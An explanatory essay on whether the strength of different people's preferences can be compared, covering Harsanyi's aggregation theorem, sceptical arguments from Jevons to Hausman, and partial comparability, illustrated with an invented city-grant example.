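# Comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and whether an AI could do it fairly

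## What does it mean to compare how strongly two people want something?

An interpersonal utility comparison is a claim about how strong one person's preferences are relative to another's, such as the claim that one neighbour wants the window open more than the other wants it shut. Economists use "utility" to mean a number that represents how highly a person ranks an outcome. These comparisons arise in welfare economics, which asks whether a policy leaves people better or worse off, and in the part of ethics that judges acts by what they do for everyone affected. They also arise when someone builds software to act for several people who want different things. Since at least 1932, when Lionel Robbins published an influential attack on such comparisons, economists have argued over whether they mean anything.

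People compare how strongly others want things all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. Voters and officials face much the same question when they decide whom the state should help. The comparison is difficult because people can observe only their own minds directly and have to infer what others feel. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, says there are at least as many views on the subject as authors writing about it, and narrows the matter to two questions: what a unit of utility is, and how anyone could compare one person's units with another's.

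An invented case with invented numbers makes both questions easier to handle. A city has one grant. It can fund classical music (M), fund research on mind-altering drugs (D), split the money equally between the two (S), or fund neither (N). Clara wants the music. She objects to the drug research so strongly that she would rather the city fund neither, and she dislikes the split because half the money would go to that research. Dev wants the research. He thinks a half-funded trial would prove little, and he mildly prefers music to nothing.

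| Option | Clara's utility | Dev's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fund music (M) | 10 | 1 |
| Fund drug research (D) | 0 | 10 |
| Split the money (S) | 1 | 3 |
| Fund neither (N) | 9 | 0 |

### What the numbers carry

Each column is a utility function, which represents one person's preferences by giving higher numbers to outcomes that person prefers. On the most minimal interpretation, only the order of the numbers matters. Clara ranks music first, then neither, then the split, then drug research, and the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 would represent that ranking as well as 10, 9, 1, 0 do. Economists call this ordinal utility, and it is enough for most of economic theory. But it doesn't show that Clara finds "neither" nearly as good as music and the split only slightly better than drug research.

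To measure the spacing, decision theorists ask about lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the procedure with fruit, but it works the same way for grants. We set Clara's best outcome, M, at 10 and her worst, D, at 0, then offer her a choice between N for certain and a lottery that gives M with some probability and D otherwise. She takes the lottery if the chance of music is very high and N if it is low, and at some chance in between she is indifferent. Her 9 for N in the table means that she is indifferent when the chance of music is 90%. Her 1 for the split means that she finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of music and a 90% chance of drug research. Dev's 3 for the split means that he finds it exactly as good as a 30% chance of drug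 research and a 70% chance of no grant.

Numbers obtained in this way are cardinal, which means that the ratios between their differences are meaningful, as well as their order. On Clara's scale, moving from drug research to no grant is a gain of 9, and moving from no grant to music is a gain of 1. Harsanyi gives a way to tell which gain is larger without using numbers. The first gain is larger exactly when Clara prefers no grant for certain to a coin toss between music and drug research. She does prefer it, which matches her scale, where no grant is 9 and the coin toss averages 5. An observer could check this from her choices, without asking her how strongly she feels.

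The method depends on Clara's choices fitting expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. She must be able to rank any two lotteries, and her rankings must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would outweigh everything else. And if she exchanges one component of a lottery for another that she likes equally well, she must like the new lottery as much as the old one. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone who satisfies such conditions has a utility function of this kind and ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Actual people violate these conditions. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, acknowledged this, mentioning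 a "love of danger", and proposed using the preferences that people would have with perfect information and careful reasoning. The mathematical result then applies, but to preferences that nobody has directly observed.

### The same preferences in other numbers

The 0 and 10 at the ends of the scale were arbitrary. Suppose Clara learns of an outcome even worse than drug research, such as a laboratory on her own street, and puts that at 0 and music at 100. If D is now at 50, then N is at 95 and S is at 55. Every number has changed, although Clara's preferences among the original outcomes are the same. The new scale is the old one multiplied by 5 with 50 added, much as Fahrenheit is Celsius multiplied by 1.8 with 32 added.

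In general, if U is a utility function for someone's preferences over lotteries, so is aU + b for any positive number a and any number b. The expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so both functions rank lotteries in the same order. No choice Clara could make, between certain outcomes or lotteries, would show which of these scales is "hers".

This freedom is harmless for one person, but it causes trouble as soon as anyone adds two people's numbers together. In the table, music has the highest sum at 10 + 1 = 11, followed by drug research at 10, no grant at 9 and the split at 4. Doubling Dev's column changes neither his preferences nor his choice in any lottery, but drug research then gets 20, music 12, no grant 9 and the split 7. An official who added up the numbers would fund the orchestra using the first set and the laboratory using the second, even with perfect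 knowledge of what Clara and Dev would choose. Jeremy Bentham, who made the sum of happiness famous as a standard for policy, saw this difficulty. In a passage that Binmore puts at the head of his paper, Bentham wrote that one might "as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

It helps to make the hidden choice visible. Let w be the relative weight, the number by which Dev's utilities are multiplied before they are added to Clara's. Music then scores 10 + w and drug research scores 10w. Music is ahead when

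10 + w > 10w, that is, when 9w < 10, or w < 10/9.

Music has the highest sum if the weight w is below 10/9 (about 1.11), and drug research does if w is above it. At exactly 10/9 the two tie. No other option wins at any positive weight. Giving no grant always scores 9, which is less than music's 10 + w. The split would need w to be above 4.5 to beat music and below 1/7 to beat drug research, which is impossible.

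The question about strength leads to the same figure. In a move from drug research to music, Clara gains 10 of her units and Dev loses 9 of his. Saying that Clara wants music over drug research more than Dev wants the reverse therefore means that 10 of her units exceed 9 of his, or again that w is below 10/9. A judgement about who cares more about this one choice limits w to a range. A judgement that they care equally would set w at exactly 10/9, which would also determine how all their other gains and losses compare.

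Using the raw table amounts to setting w = 1, which isn't a neutral choice, because whoever drew up the table decided that both scales would run from 0 to 10. There are mathematical rules for fixing the weight, such as giving every person's scale the same length, but each needs its own defence. In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi points out that even identical preferences over uncertain prospects leave the zero points and the units open. If Dev had a sister who would make every choice exactly as he does, those choices would be consistent with her caring ten times as much as he does or a tenth as much.

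### Levels and differences

One can compare Clara's utility with Dev's by level, asking whether she would be better off under one outcome than he would be under another, or by difference, asking whether she gains more from some change than he loses. "How strongly does she want it?" is nearly always a question about differences, because to want something is to want it rather than some alternative. The Mozart ticket should go to the friend for whom it makes the largest difference, who may well be the happiest of the group already.

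Ethical theories differ in which comparisons they need. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility, so it needs only comparisons of differences. Adding 5 to each of Clara's numbers changes the four sums to 16, 15, 14 and 9, but their order stays the same. The maximin rule, which Harsanyi discusses as the utility-based version of John Rawls's theory of justice, picks the outcome in which the worst-off person has the highest utility, so it needs comparisons of levels. (Rawls later measured disadvantage by resources he called primary goods instead of by utility.) Adding a constant to one person's numbers can therefore change which outcome maximin picks. In the original table, music ties with the split because the lower number in each is 1. Adding 5 to Clara's numbers makes drug research win, because its lower number rises to 5. Adding 5 to Dev's numbers instead makes music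 win, with a lower number of 6.

Comparisons of levels and comparisons of differences are not wholly independent. Suppose Clara's and Dev's utilities are cardinal and their levels are comparable. Suppose also that Clara with music is exactly as well off as Dev with his research, and that Clara with drug research is exactly as badly off as Dev with no grant. Then the gap between Clara's two outcomes must equal the gap between Dev's. Each gap is 10 on that person's own scale, so w must be 1. Harsanyi concludes that anyone who takes utility to be cardinal and accepts comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of differences. Someone who takes utility to be merely ordinal may accept comparisons of levels alone. But that person cannot accept comparisons of differences between people without becoming a cardinalist, because measuring each of Clara's gains against Dev's would also measure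 her gains against one another.

### Wanting, enjoying and faring well

So far the numbers represent only preferences. A preference is satisfied when the world turns out as the person wants, whether or not he feels anything as a result. Clara's wish for the city to have an orchestra can be satisfied even if she never buys a ticket, and Dev's wish for a trial can be satisfied even if he dies before the results come out. Pleasure is different from preference satisfaction, and well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it, may differ from both. A comparison of one does not automatically apply to the others.

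Comparing enjoyment also has difficulties that comparing choices does not. Harsanyi thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated the problem for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, but he made an exception for culture. When people admired a very esoteric form of abstract art that he did not enjoy, he thought there might be no way to tell whether they enjoyed it greatly or deceived themselves. He added that few public decisions depend on such cases. However, a decision about whether to give an orchestra a grant comes close.

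The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection from the 1970s onwards. He argued that lottery-based utilities help predict what people choose under risk, but that nobody has to use the same numbers to describe welfare. For example, the lottery choices that gave Clara a 9 for "no grant" fit two explanations. Having no grant could be nearly as good for her as having music, or she could hate gambling when drug research is among the prizes and demand very favourable odds before she will risk it.

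Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a numerical example. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, it is about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Someone who adds up utilities here is therefore giving priority to the worse off rather than adding up well-being.

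Two replies try to close the gap between preference and well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, begin with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by summing people's welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies expected utility theory and respects unanimous preferences. They then prove that the observer's welfare numbers must themselves be lottery-based utilities. This answers Sen within their framework, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the extension exists, which someone who sides with Sen need not accept. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the word "well-being", at least before decision theory, did not refer to any one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to define it precisely using lotteries. She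 calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". If she is right, the gap shrinks for each individual. But neither reply puts Clara and Dev on a common scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin obtain a weighted sum but say they have not shown the weights to be equal, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem showing that a city council can hardly make sensible decisions without weighting people's preferences against each other. This holds even if the numbers don't determine the weights and the council refuses to add anything up.

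The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a collective ranking, which may be the ranking of a committee, a single official or a computer program. It has four assumptions. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility theory. So does the collective ranking. Everyone involved uses the same probabilities. And the collective ranking respects the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. It follows that the collective ranking has a utility function of the form

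U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + constant,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utility functions and a₁ to aₙ are weights.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato sets out how the constraints on the weights depend on the exact form of the Pareto condition. If the collective need only be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, some weights may be negative, so that making a person happier would count against an option. If the collective must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it must also strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, every weight is positive. The discussion below uses this last version, the strong Pareto condition.

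Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the result with almost no algebra. Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let x be the value, from the collective point of view, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where both getting bananas is 1 and both getting coconuts is 0. Now suppose there are two possible coin tosses. On the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. On the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of getting each fruit under either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good.

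The first toss is worth half of x. The value of the second depends partly on the value of giving Ann an apple while Bob has a coconut. Because Bob's fruit is held constant, the collective ranking follows Ann's. If her utility for an apple is a, she is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Her apple is therefore worth aα, where α is the collective value of "Ann gets a banana, Bob a coconut". In the same way, Bob's strawberry is worth sβ, where s is his utility for it and β is the collective value of the opposite lopsided outcome. The second toss is worth half of aα + sβ, and setting the two values equal gives x = aα + sβ.

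That is a weighted sum. The proof shows that its weights, α and β, come from how the collective ranking places outcomes in which one person gets everything they could want and the other gets nothing. Ann's and Bob's own preferences don't determine these weights, because each of them ranks only the fruit they get themselves.

The theorem's assumptions rule out two of Clara and Dev's four options. No grant is ruled out because both prefer music to it. The split is ruled out because both would rather toss a coin between music and drug research. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5 for Clara and 5.5 for Dev, while the split gives them 1 and 3. The assumptions don't determine the choice between music and drug research, because either is consistent with some positive weight.

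A council that meets the assumptions ranks the options as if it had chosen a weight, even if no one has mentioned one. Suppose it would fund drug research over music, and that it is indifferent between music for certain and a lottery with a 3 in 11 chance of drug research and otherwise no grant. The weight, w, can then be worked out from the table. Music scores 10 + w, and the lottery scores 3/11 of 10w plus 8/11 of 9, so the two are equal only if w = 2. Harsanyi compared this with probability, in a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote. He argued that a rational person who lacks the evidence to assign objective probabilities must still act as if she had assigned some, and that a person who judges policies rationally and impartially must likewise act as if she had compared people's utilities in quantity.

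The weight of 2 depends on the scale used for Dev's utilities, so it doesn't show that the council values Dev twice as much as Clara. Had the table listed his utilities as 20, 6, 2 and 0, the same council with the same ranking would have had a weight of 1. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, list this among three problems with the theorem's weights. The first is that the weights may be negative, which the strong Pareto condition rules out. The second is that more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking. This can't happen if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent, and Clara and Dev meet this requirement. The third problem, which Sen raised, is that the weights depend on which utility functions someone happened to write down. Mongin (1994) quotes Sen's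 demand for weights fixed independently of the utilities to be added, and in particular for weights equal to 1.

To get equal weights, and so the plain sum, d'Aspremont and Mongin add an axiom of anonymity. It requires that exchanging two people's utility numbers leave the outcome as good as before, so that 10 for Clara and 1 for Dev is as good as 1 for Clara and 10 for Dev. But the plain sum selects music with the original table and drug research if Dev's column is doubled. The axiom ensures that everyone's numbers are treated equally, but someone still has to decide how to assign those numbers so that the people are treated equally too.

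One could also escape the theorem by giving up one of its assumptions, each of which has critics. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair-minded group might prefer tossing a coin between two claimants to giving the prize to either one outright. Expected utility theory rules this out, because it never ranks a lottery above the better of its two prizes. The theorem also requires people to share the same probabilities, which is more demanding than it looks. Suppose the city proposes to fund music if a referendum passes and drug research if it fails. Clara is sure it will pass and Dev is sure it will fail, so both prefer the proposal to a fair coin toss between the two. Yet no single probability of passing would make the proposal better than the coin toss for both of them. They agree only because they disagree about the facts, so it is hard to see why a council should feel bound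 by their agreement.

Philosophers who accept the assumptions still disagree about what the theorem implies for comparisons between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe three positions. John Broome held that the theorem presupposes that such comparisons are possible. Richard Jeffrey thought one could derive them by starting from a collective ranking that people judge to be fair and inferring the weights from it. Jacob Nebel argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes comparisons nor implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him, because α and β in the proof measure collective value and never compare Ann's good directly with Bob's. The fruit proof seems to support their view. Jeffrey's method needs a ranking that people already judge to be fair, and in the grant case they disagree about which ranking is fair. Harsanyi himself acknowledged in a note to the 1955 paper that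 value judgements might affect the weights. He thought further axioms could exclude those judgements only to the extent that comparisons between people have an independent objective basis.

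## Is there a fact about who wants something more?

Harsanyi's note leaves open whether comparisons between people have an objective basis. Many economists have held that they don't. On their view, someone could know everything Clara and Dev would ever choose, watch their faces and scan their brains, and still have no factual grounds for one relative weight over another. A council that picks a value for w would then be taking a moral or political position rather than reporting a fact about Clara or Dev.

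### The sceptical argument

In *The Theory of Political Economy*, published in the 1870s, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that one person might feel everything a thousand times more strongly than another and nobody could ever discover it, because people weigh their motives only against other motives of their own. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," he concluded. Robbins added in 1932 that introspection doesn't help, since A cannot use it to measure what goes on in B's mind, and that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes both passages and calls the denial of comparisons the orthodox view in economics. According to Narens and Luce (1983), economists who reject comparisons usually rely on principles like Jevons's.

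Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The strength of a desire is private. Clara feels how much she wants the music, and nobody else does.
2. Other people can go only by what they observe, and whatever they observe fits more than one scale.
3. If no possible observation could decide between two scales, no fact makes one of them correct.
4. The claim that Clara wants music more than Dev wants his research therefore states no fact, and anyone who makes it is expressing a value judgement.

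Jevons's proviso about the ratio matters because an observer would notice if Dev came to care a thousand times more only about his research, since his choices between lotteries would change. His choices would stay the same if he came to care a thousand times more about everything, just as they do when his whole column is doubled.

Robbins denied that an economist could make interpersonal comparisons as a scientist, but he did not conclude that people should stop making them. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that Robbins called these comparisons "purely normative" and without scientific content, but still gave such normative analysis an important role in economics. One response to his critique, which Pivato (2009) describes in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, is to let economists recommend only changes that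 make nobody worse off and leave everything else to politics. An economist following that rule could tell the city that funding music is better than funding neither project, because Clara and Dev both think so, but she could not recommend a choice between music and drug research.

### From no observation to no fact

List agrees that observations fit more than one scale, and he makes a stronger case for this than Jevons did. He grants the observer evidence that nobody actually has: every choice between lotteries, plus some further reading, such as facial expression, heartbeat or neural activity, that rises with utility and can be measured on the same scale for everyone. Suppose Clara with music and Dev with his research both give a reading of 70. To conclude that they are equally pleased, we have to assume that equal readings go with equal utilities in different people, which the readings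 can't establish. An opponent can insist that Dev's utilities are ten times as large as they look and that his body shows only a tenth as much per unit of utility. The two changes cancel, so the revised theory fits the evidence as well as the original.

Adrian Piper reaches a similar result in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* by imagining a "utility mole" on the skin that anyone could read like a thermometer. The mole would remove the difficulty of seeing into someone else's mind, but Piper argues that comparing people's utilities would still be difficult because they are different subjects.

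So the evidence doesn't settle these comparisons, but that doesn't tell us whether there is a fact about them. List separates the two issues. Observations *underdetermine* a theory if they are consistent with both the theory and an incompatible rival, which is a matter of logic. A question is *indeterminate* if, in addition, no independent fact makes one of the rivals true. Logic alone can't establish this, because it is a claim about the world.

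List takes the distinction from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that physics describes facts even though observations underdetermine it too. He thought translation was different. Suppose a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" exactly when a rabbit is in view. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", or as "undetached rabbit part" if the translation of other sentences is adjusted to match. Quine held that no evidence could ever decide between such translations and that no further fact made one of them right. A sceptic who applies his view to utility needs a reason to treat desire like translation rather than like physics.

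One such reason is strict empiricism, which holds that it is meaningless to posit a difference that no evidence could reveal. This principle would rule out more than comparisons. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, connects comparisons with the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can have objective knowledge of other people's subjective states. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, treats comparison as a special case of that problem. Everything Clara observes about Dev is, strictly speaking, consistent with his feeling nothing at all. If there could be no fact without a decisive observation, there would be no fact about whether Dev is disappointed when the city turns him down. Robbins can't have wanted that conclusion, because his argument assumes that something is going on in B's mind.

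A more careful sceptic can say that the two cases differ, because supposing that Dev has desires helps to explain what he does, but supposing that they are stronger or weaker than Clara's explains nothing further about either of them. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, develops this thought by considering three theories about two people who behave alike in every way. On one theory, their preferences are equally strong. On another, the preferences differ in strength although the numbers match, and the third leaves the question open. All three explain the behaviour equally well.

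Harsanyi had argued that good scientific method favours the first theory, because a hidden difference with no visible effect is an unnecessary hypothesis. Rossi replies that the silent theory makes even fewer assumptions. He also doubts that simplicity, which is convenient for the theorist, is evidence of what the world is like.

This argument is better than the appeal to empiricism, but it doesn't show that there is no fact. We can explain why Clara can't reach a shelf without comparing her height with Dev's, yet one of them is taller, because each has a height. If the strength of a desire is an amount of something in a person, as height is, then one of two desires is stronger or they are equal, even if nobody can find out which. The sceptical argument relies on the unsupported assumption that strength is only a relation among one person's own options. Comparing Clara's desire with Dev's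 would then be like asking whether second place in one race is higher than second place in another.

List concludes that even someone who denies the fact can go on comparing. Translators keep translating even though "undetached rabbit part" is possible, because they follow conventions that are not arbitrary. List suggests two such conventions for utility. People could assume, as a rule of method, that equal outward signs go with equal utilities. Or they could choose two reference conditions, such as deprivation and having one's needs fully met, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is an equal gain for everybody. If that move were worth 200 units on Clara's scale and 250 on Dev's, w would be 200/250, or 0.8, and music would win. This answers the claim that comparisons are impossible, but not Robbins's objection, since List himself describes the choice of reference conditions as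 normative, and a council that picked different ones could get a weight above 10/9.

Coakley (2016) is more optimistic, and suggests that the whole problem may be one of evidence. That would help with the worry about seeing into other minds, and perhaps with the worry that the same information fits many sets of numbers. But evidence has to be evidence of something, which leaves the question of what a fact about the strength of a preference would consist in.

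### If welfare is only getting what one prefers

Many economists would say that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, and that utility only shows where an outcome stands in her ranking. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995) argues against this view of welfare from three premises. The first is that if welfare is preference satisfaction, the only correct way to compare people is to treat everyone's best outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. The second is that comparisons made this way are ethically unacceptable. The third is that a theory of welfare that permits no acceptable comparisons should be rejected, because benevolence and justice both require comparing how people fare.

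He spends most of the paper on the opening premise. If only the order of someone's preferences carries information, there is almost nothing to compare beyond whether each person is at the top of their ranking, at the bottom, or somewhere in between. Counting the outcomes above and below doesn't help, because the number depends on how finely one divides them, and once lotteries are included there are infinitely many on both sides.

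Cardinal utility helps compare two people's preferences only if each person's scale has a best and a worst outcome, so that we can ask how far up their own scale each person is. Otherwise, the distance above and below any point is unlimited for both people. Hausman argues that if welfare is preference satisfaction, the claim that Dev's worst outcome is worse than Clara's has no meaning, because no preference is satisfied at the bottom of a ranking and neither person can have less satisfaction than none. Anyone who thinks otherwise is relying on another idea of welfare, such as suffering, which the theory was supposed to replace.

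These scales run from the worst thing a person has ever conceived of to the best, not from the worst available option to the best. So Clara's and Dev's figures of 0 and 10 are not Hausman's. If the four grant outcomes covered 2% of Clara's full scale and 1% of Dev's, a unit in Dev's column would count half as much as one in Clara's, and w would be 0.5.

This also shows why Hausman finds the comparisons implausible. Imagine two people who live equally comfortable lives, one of whom is unusually good at imagining bliss. Her life ranks lower on her scale than it otherwise would, so she counts as worse off. If she were instead unusually good at imagining torments, she would count as better off. Other critics had used such examples against the zero-one rule, which equates everyone's extremes and which its defenders had presented as fair. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*,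 raise a related doubt about giving every subject the same range of welfare, since some may be capable of more intense experiences than others. Hausman thinks such objections are sound but misdirected. In his view, the rule correctly measures how far preferences are satisfied, and if the result does not look like a measure of welfare, then welfare is something other than preference satisfaction.

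Hausman also objects to the weaker claim that satisfied preferences are only a sign of welfare. He argues that preference satisfaction is too difficult to measure to be a useful sign, and that an economist who treats it as one still has to say what welfare is.

The obvious reply is that other scalings exist. List's reference conditions provide one, since the two points that everyone shares don't mathematically have to be the top and the bottom. Ruth Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to permit ethically acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible theories of the good. The theory that welfare is pleasure might be one of them, because it still has to deal with Jevons's mind that feels everything a thousand times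 more strongly.

Hausman can grant that people may rescale preferences however they like, because he claims that only one scaling measures *satisfaction* as the theory defines it. Pointing to other scalings therefore doesn't quite answer him. To answer him, one has to hold that a preference has a strength beyond its place in a ranking. Rossi writes this way when he says that two people may both score 0.5 between their best and worst options even though one of them prefers everything with ten times the intensity. For Hausman, that intensity is not part of preference satisfaction. Most people, asked whether Clara wants music more than Dev wants his research, would take the question to be about that intensity. If so, Hausman's argument shows that rankings can't supply a fact about strength, but it leaves open whether there is one.

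### Are people alike enough to compare?

People behave as if there were a fact about who wants something more. Rossi uses Richard Jeffrey's example of two children choosing soup for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomato repulsive, while his sister Eve mildly prefers tomato. They agree to open the chowder because both are convinced that he cares more. Rossi points out that this shows only what the children believe. Perhaps everyone who compares the strength of preferences is making the same mistake, or perhaps they are judging whose reasons are better. An argument that such facts exist has to identify something that would make the children's belief true.

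The American philosopher Donald Davidson looked for such a fact in what people must do to understand one another. As Rossi presents the argument, an interpreter can make sense of Dev's words and movements only by assuming that he is broadly rational and shares many of her beliefs and values. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. If she can attribute desires to him only by using her own as the standard, she is already comparing his desires with hers. On one reading of Davidson, interpreting him therefore involves comparing the strength of their desires.

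Rossi thinks charity cannot establish this much. To predict that Dev will pick his research over music, the interpreter needs to know only that he wants it more than music, not how strongly he wants it compared with her own desires. And even if charity ensures that most of the beliefs people share are true, their beliefs about who wants something more could be among the exceptions. The objection seems right for an isolated choice. It is less clearly right for a person's whole life, because interpreters do say things like "he hardly cares about anything", and it would be odd to claim that such remarks explain nothing. Williams (2023) also defends the ordinary practice of comparing people's desires. He thinks sceptics doubt these comparisons because they are puzzled about what could ground them, and he tries to answer with a theory of the more basic facts that give a desire its strength.

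Pivato argues from how people compare their own past and future selves. A woman says that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager. Someone deciding whether to start therapy or get an education compares how different future selves would fare. The teenager and the adult may differ in personality, values and tastes as much as two strangers do. If people can compare such different selves, Pivato argues, they can probably make some comparisons between different people. However, the woman remembers being the teenager, while Clara has no memory of being Dev. A sceptic can also ask how the woman knows that she remembers the strength of her old feelings accurately.

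In 1995, the philosopher Alvin Goldman claimed that ordinary people compare the strength of preferences by simulating what others feel, and that this method is reliable. Rossi sets out both claims in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*. The second claim depends on people having similar psychologies. In a passage that Schulz quotes, Goldman suggests that natural selection has made humans "a population of hyper-similar individuals", but he admits that firm evidence for this would not be easy to get.

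Schulz reconstructs the reasoning through an analogy with the liver. Livers work in much the same way in all healthy humans, for two reasons. There is roughly one best way for a liver to work, so natural selection favours it in everyone. Humans also share recent ancestors and interbreed, so their genes differ by only about 0.1%. Wanting things matters at least as much to survival as having a good liver. One would therefore expect the mechanisms that produce wants to be much the same in everyone too, even though what people want varies with their circumstances.

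Schulz finds this argument inadequate, for several reasons:

- Broad similarity leaves room for differences that matter. Most sugar maple leaves are between three and six inches across, so one normal leaf can be twice as wide as another. If people's desires varied that much, the grant decision would stay open.
- Selection produces uniformity only when there is a single best design. Where several designs work equally well, different populations can settle on different ones. Tibetan highlanders, for example, produce haemoglobin differently from other people.
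- Culture shapes minds much more than it shapes livers. Humans may have evolved an ability to pick up ways of valuing things from those around them, and no one universal way of doing it.

Jevons's proviso makes the difficulty worse. Selection can act only on differences that affect what organisms do or how their bodies function. If multiplying all of Dev's desires by ten would leave every choice unchanged, it would also leave his number of descendants unchanged, unless the stronger feelings had some other physical effect. The argument from selection therefore supports claims about how people trade one good against another, but offers little support for a common unit.

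Schulz accepts that the scale may make no difference to behaviour, and bases a revised argument on culture. People learn how much to feel, as well as what to want, from stories, songs and rituals. Stoic lectures and Buddhist teachings recommend restraint, while the biblical story of Jacob, who tears his clothes and refuses comfort, presents overwhelming grief as fitting. Such material can teach people what to expect as normal, which sets the zero of a scale, and how large a departure is worth noticing, which sets its unit. The same stories also teach useful things, such as how to farm or treat neighbours, so a culture that keeps a story for its farming advice will pass on the scale too.

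He illustrates this with a computer model. Ten founding families each start with one of 100 farming practices and one of 100 utility scales, both picked at random. The society's myth consists of the practice and scale of the family whose practice is nearest the best one. Families that farm better are more likely to have children. The children copy their parents with small random errors and then, as they grow up, shift towards the myth. In one run the whole society ended up with scales between 70 and 80, and in another with scales between 25 and 35, although the scale had no effect on anyone's survival. The less attention people paid to the myth's scale, the more their own scales varied.

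Schulz concludes that comparisons are sometimes possible, and more likely within a culture than across cultures. The model gives this modest support. The children in it converge because its rules move them towards the myth's scale, so it shows how a common scale could spread if people learn such things, but not whether they do. Schulz concedes that people may learn only how to express their feelings, in which case a man brought up on Stoic lectures might feel as much as Jacob did and say less about it. The argument also assumes that there could be a fact about who wants something more. For those who accept this, it is a reason to expect people in one culture to resemble each other, but it is no reply to someone who thinks resemblance of this kind makes no sense.

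Even if Schulz is right, the answer for Clara and Dev is uncertain. They live in the same city and probably grew up with many of the same stories. But people who love orchestras may have learned rather different lessons about how strongly to feel than people who campaign for research on mind-altering drugs. Schulz notes that the line between a culture and a subculture is not always clear.

### Rough comparisons

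None of these arguments comes close to showing that w has an exact value anyone could find, but they may not need to. In the 1970s Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the loss of all the other Romans. Hardly anyone needs a precise scale to answer. Sen proposed a middle position, now known as partial comparability, in which people can know enough to narrow the weights to a range but not enough to say where in that range they lie.

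For two people, w is given an interval instead of a single value, and one option counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the interval. Scores change at a constant rate as w changes, so checking the two ends is enough. Suppose everything known about Clara and Dev supports an interval from 0.5 to 2, so that one of Dev's units counts for between half and twice as much as one of Clara's. The table below applies this test to each pair of options.

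| Comparison | Lead at weight w | At w = 0.5 | At w = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music over neither | 1 + w | 1.5 | 3 | Music is better |
| Music over the split | 9 − 2w | 8 | 5 | Music is better |
| Neither over the split | 8 − 3w | 6.5 | 2 | Neither is better |
| Drug research over the split | 7w − 1 | 2.5 | 13 | Drug research is better |
| Music over drug research | 10 − 9w | 5.5 | −8 | Undecided |
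| Drug research over neither | 10w − 9 | −4 | 11 | Undecided |

Clara and Dev agree about only one of these pairs, where both prefer music to neither. The interval settles three more pairs, on which they disagree. It doesn't settle the choice the city most wants to settle, between music and drug research. The tie point of 10/9 lies between 0.5 and 2, so music wins at one end of the interval and drug research at the other. Even much better information might not settle that choice. An interval from 1 to 1.2 would be far more precise than anyone's intuitions about strangers, but it would still contain 10/9.

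"Undecided" does not mean that the two options are equally good. Music is better than no grant, so if drug research were exactly as good as music, it would also be better than no grant. But the interval leaves the comparison between drug research and no grant undecided too.

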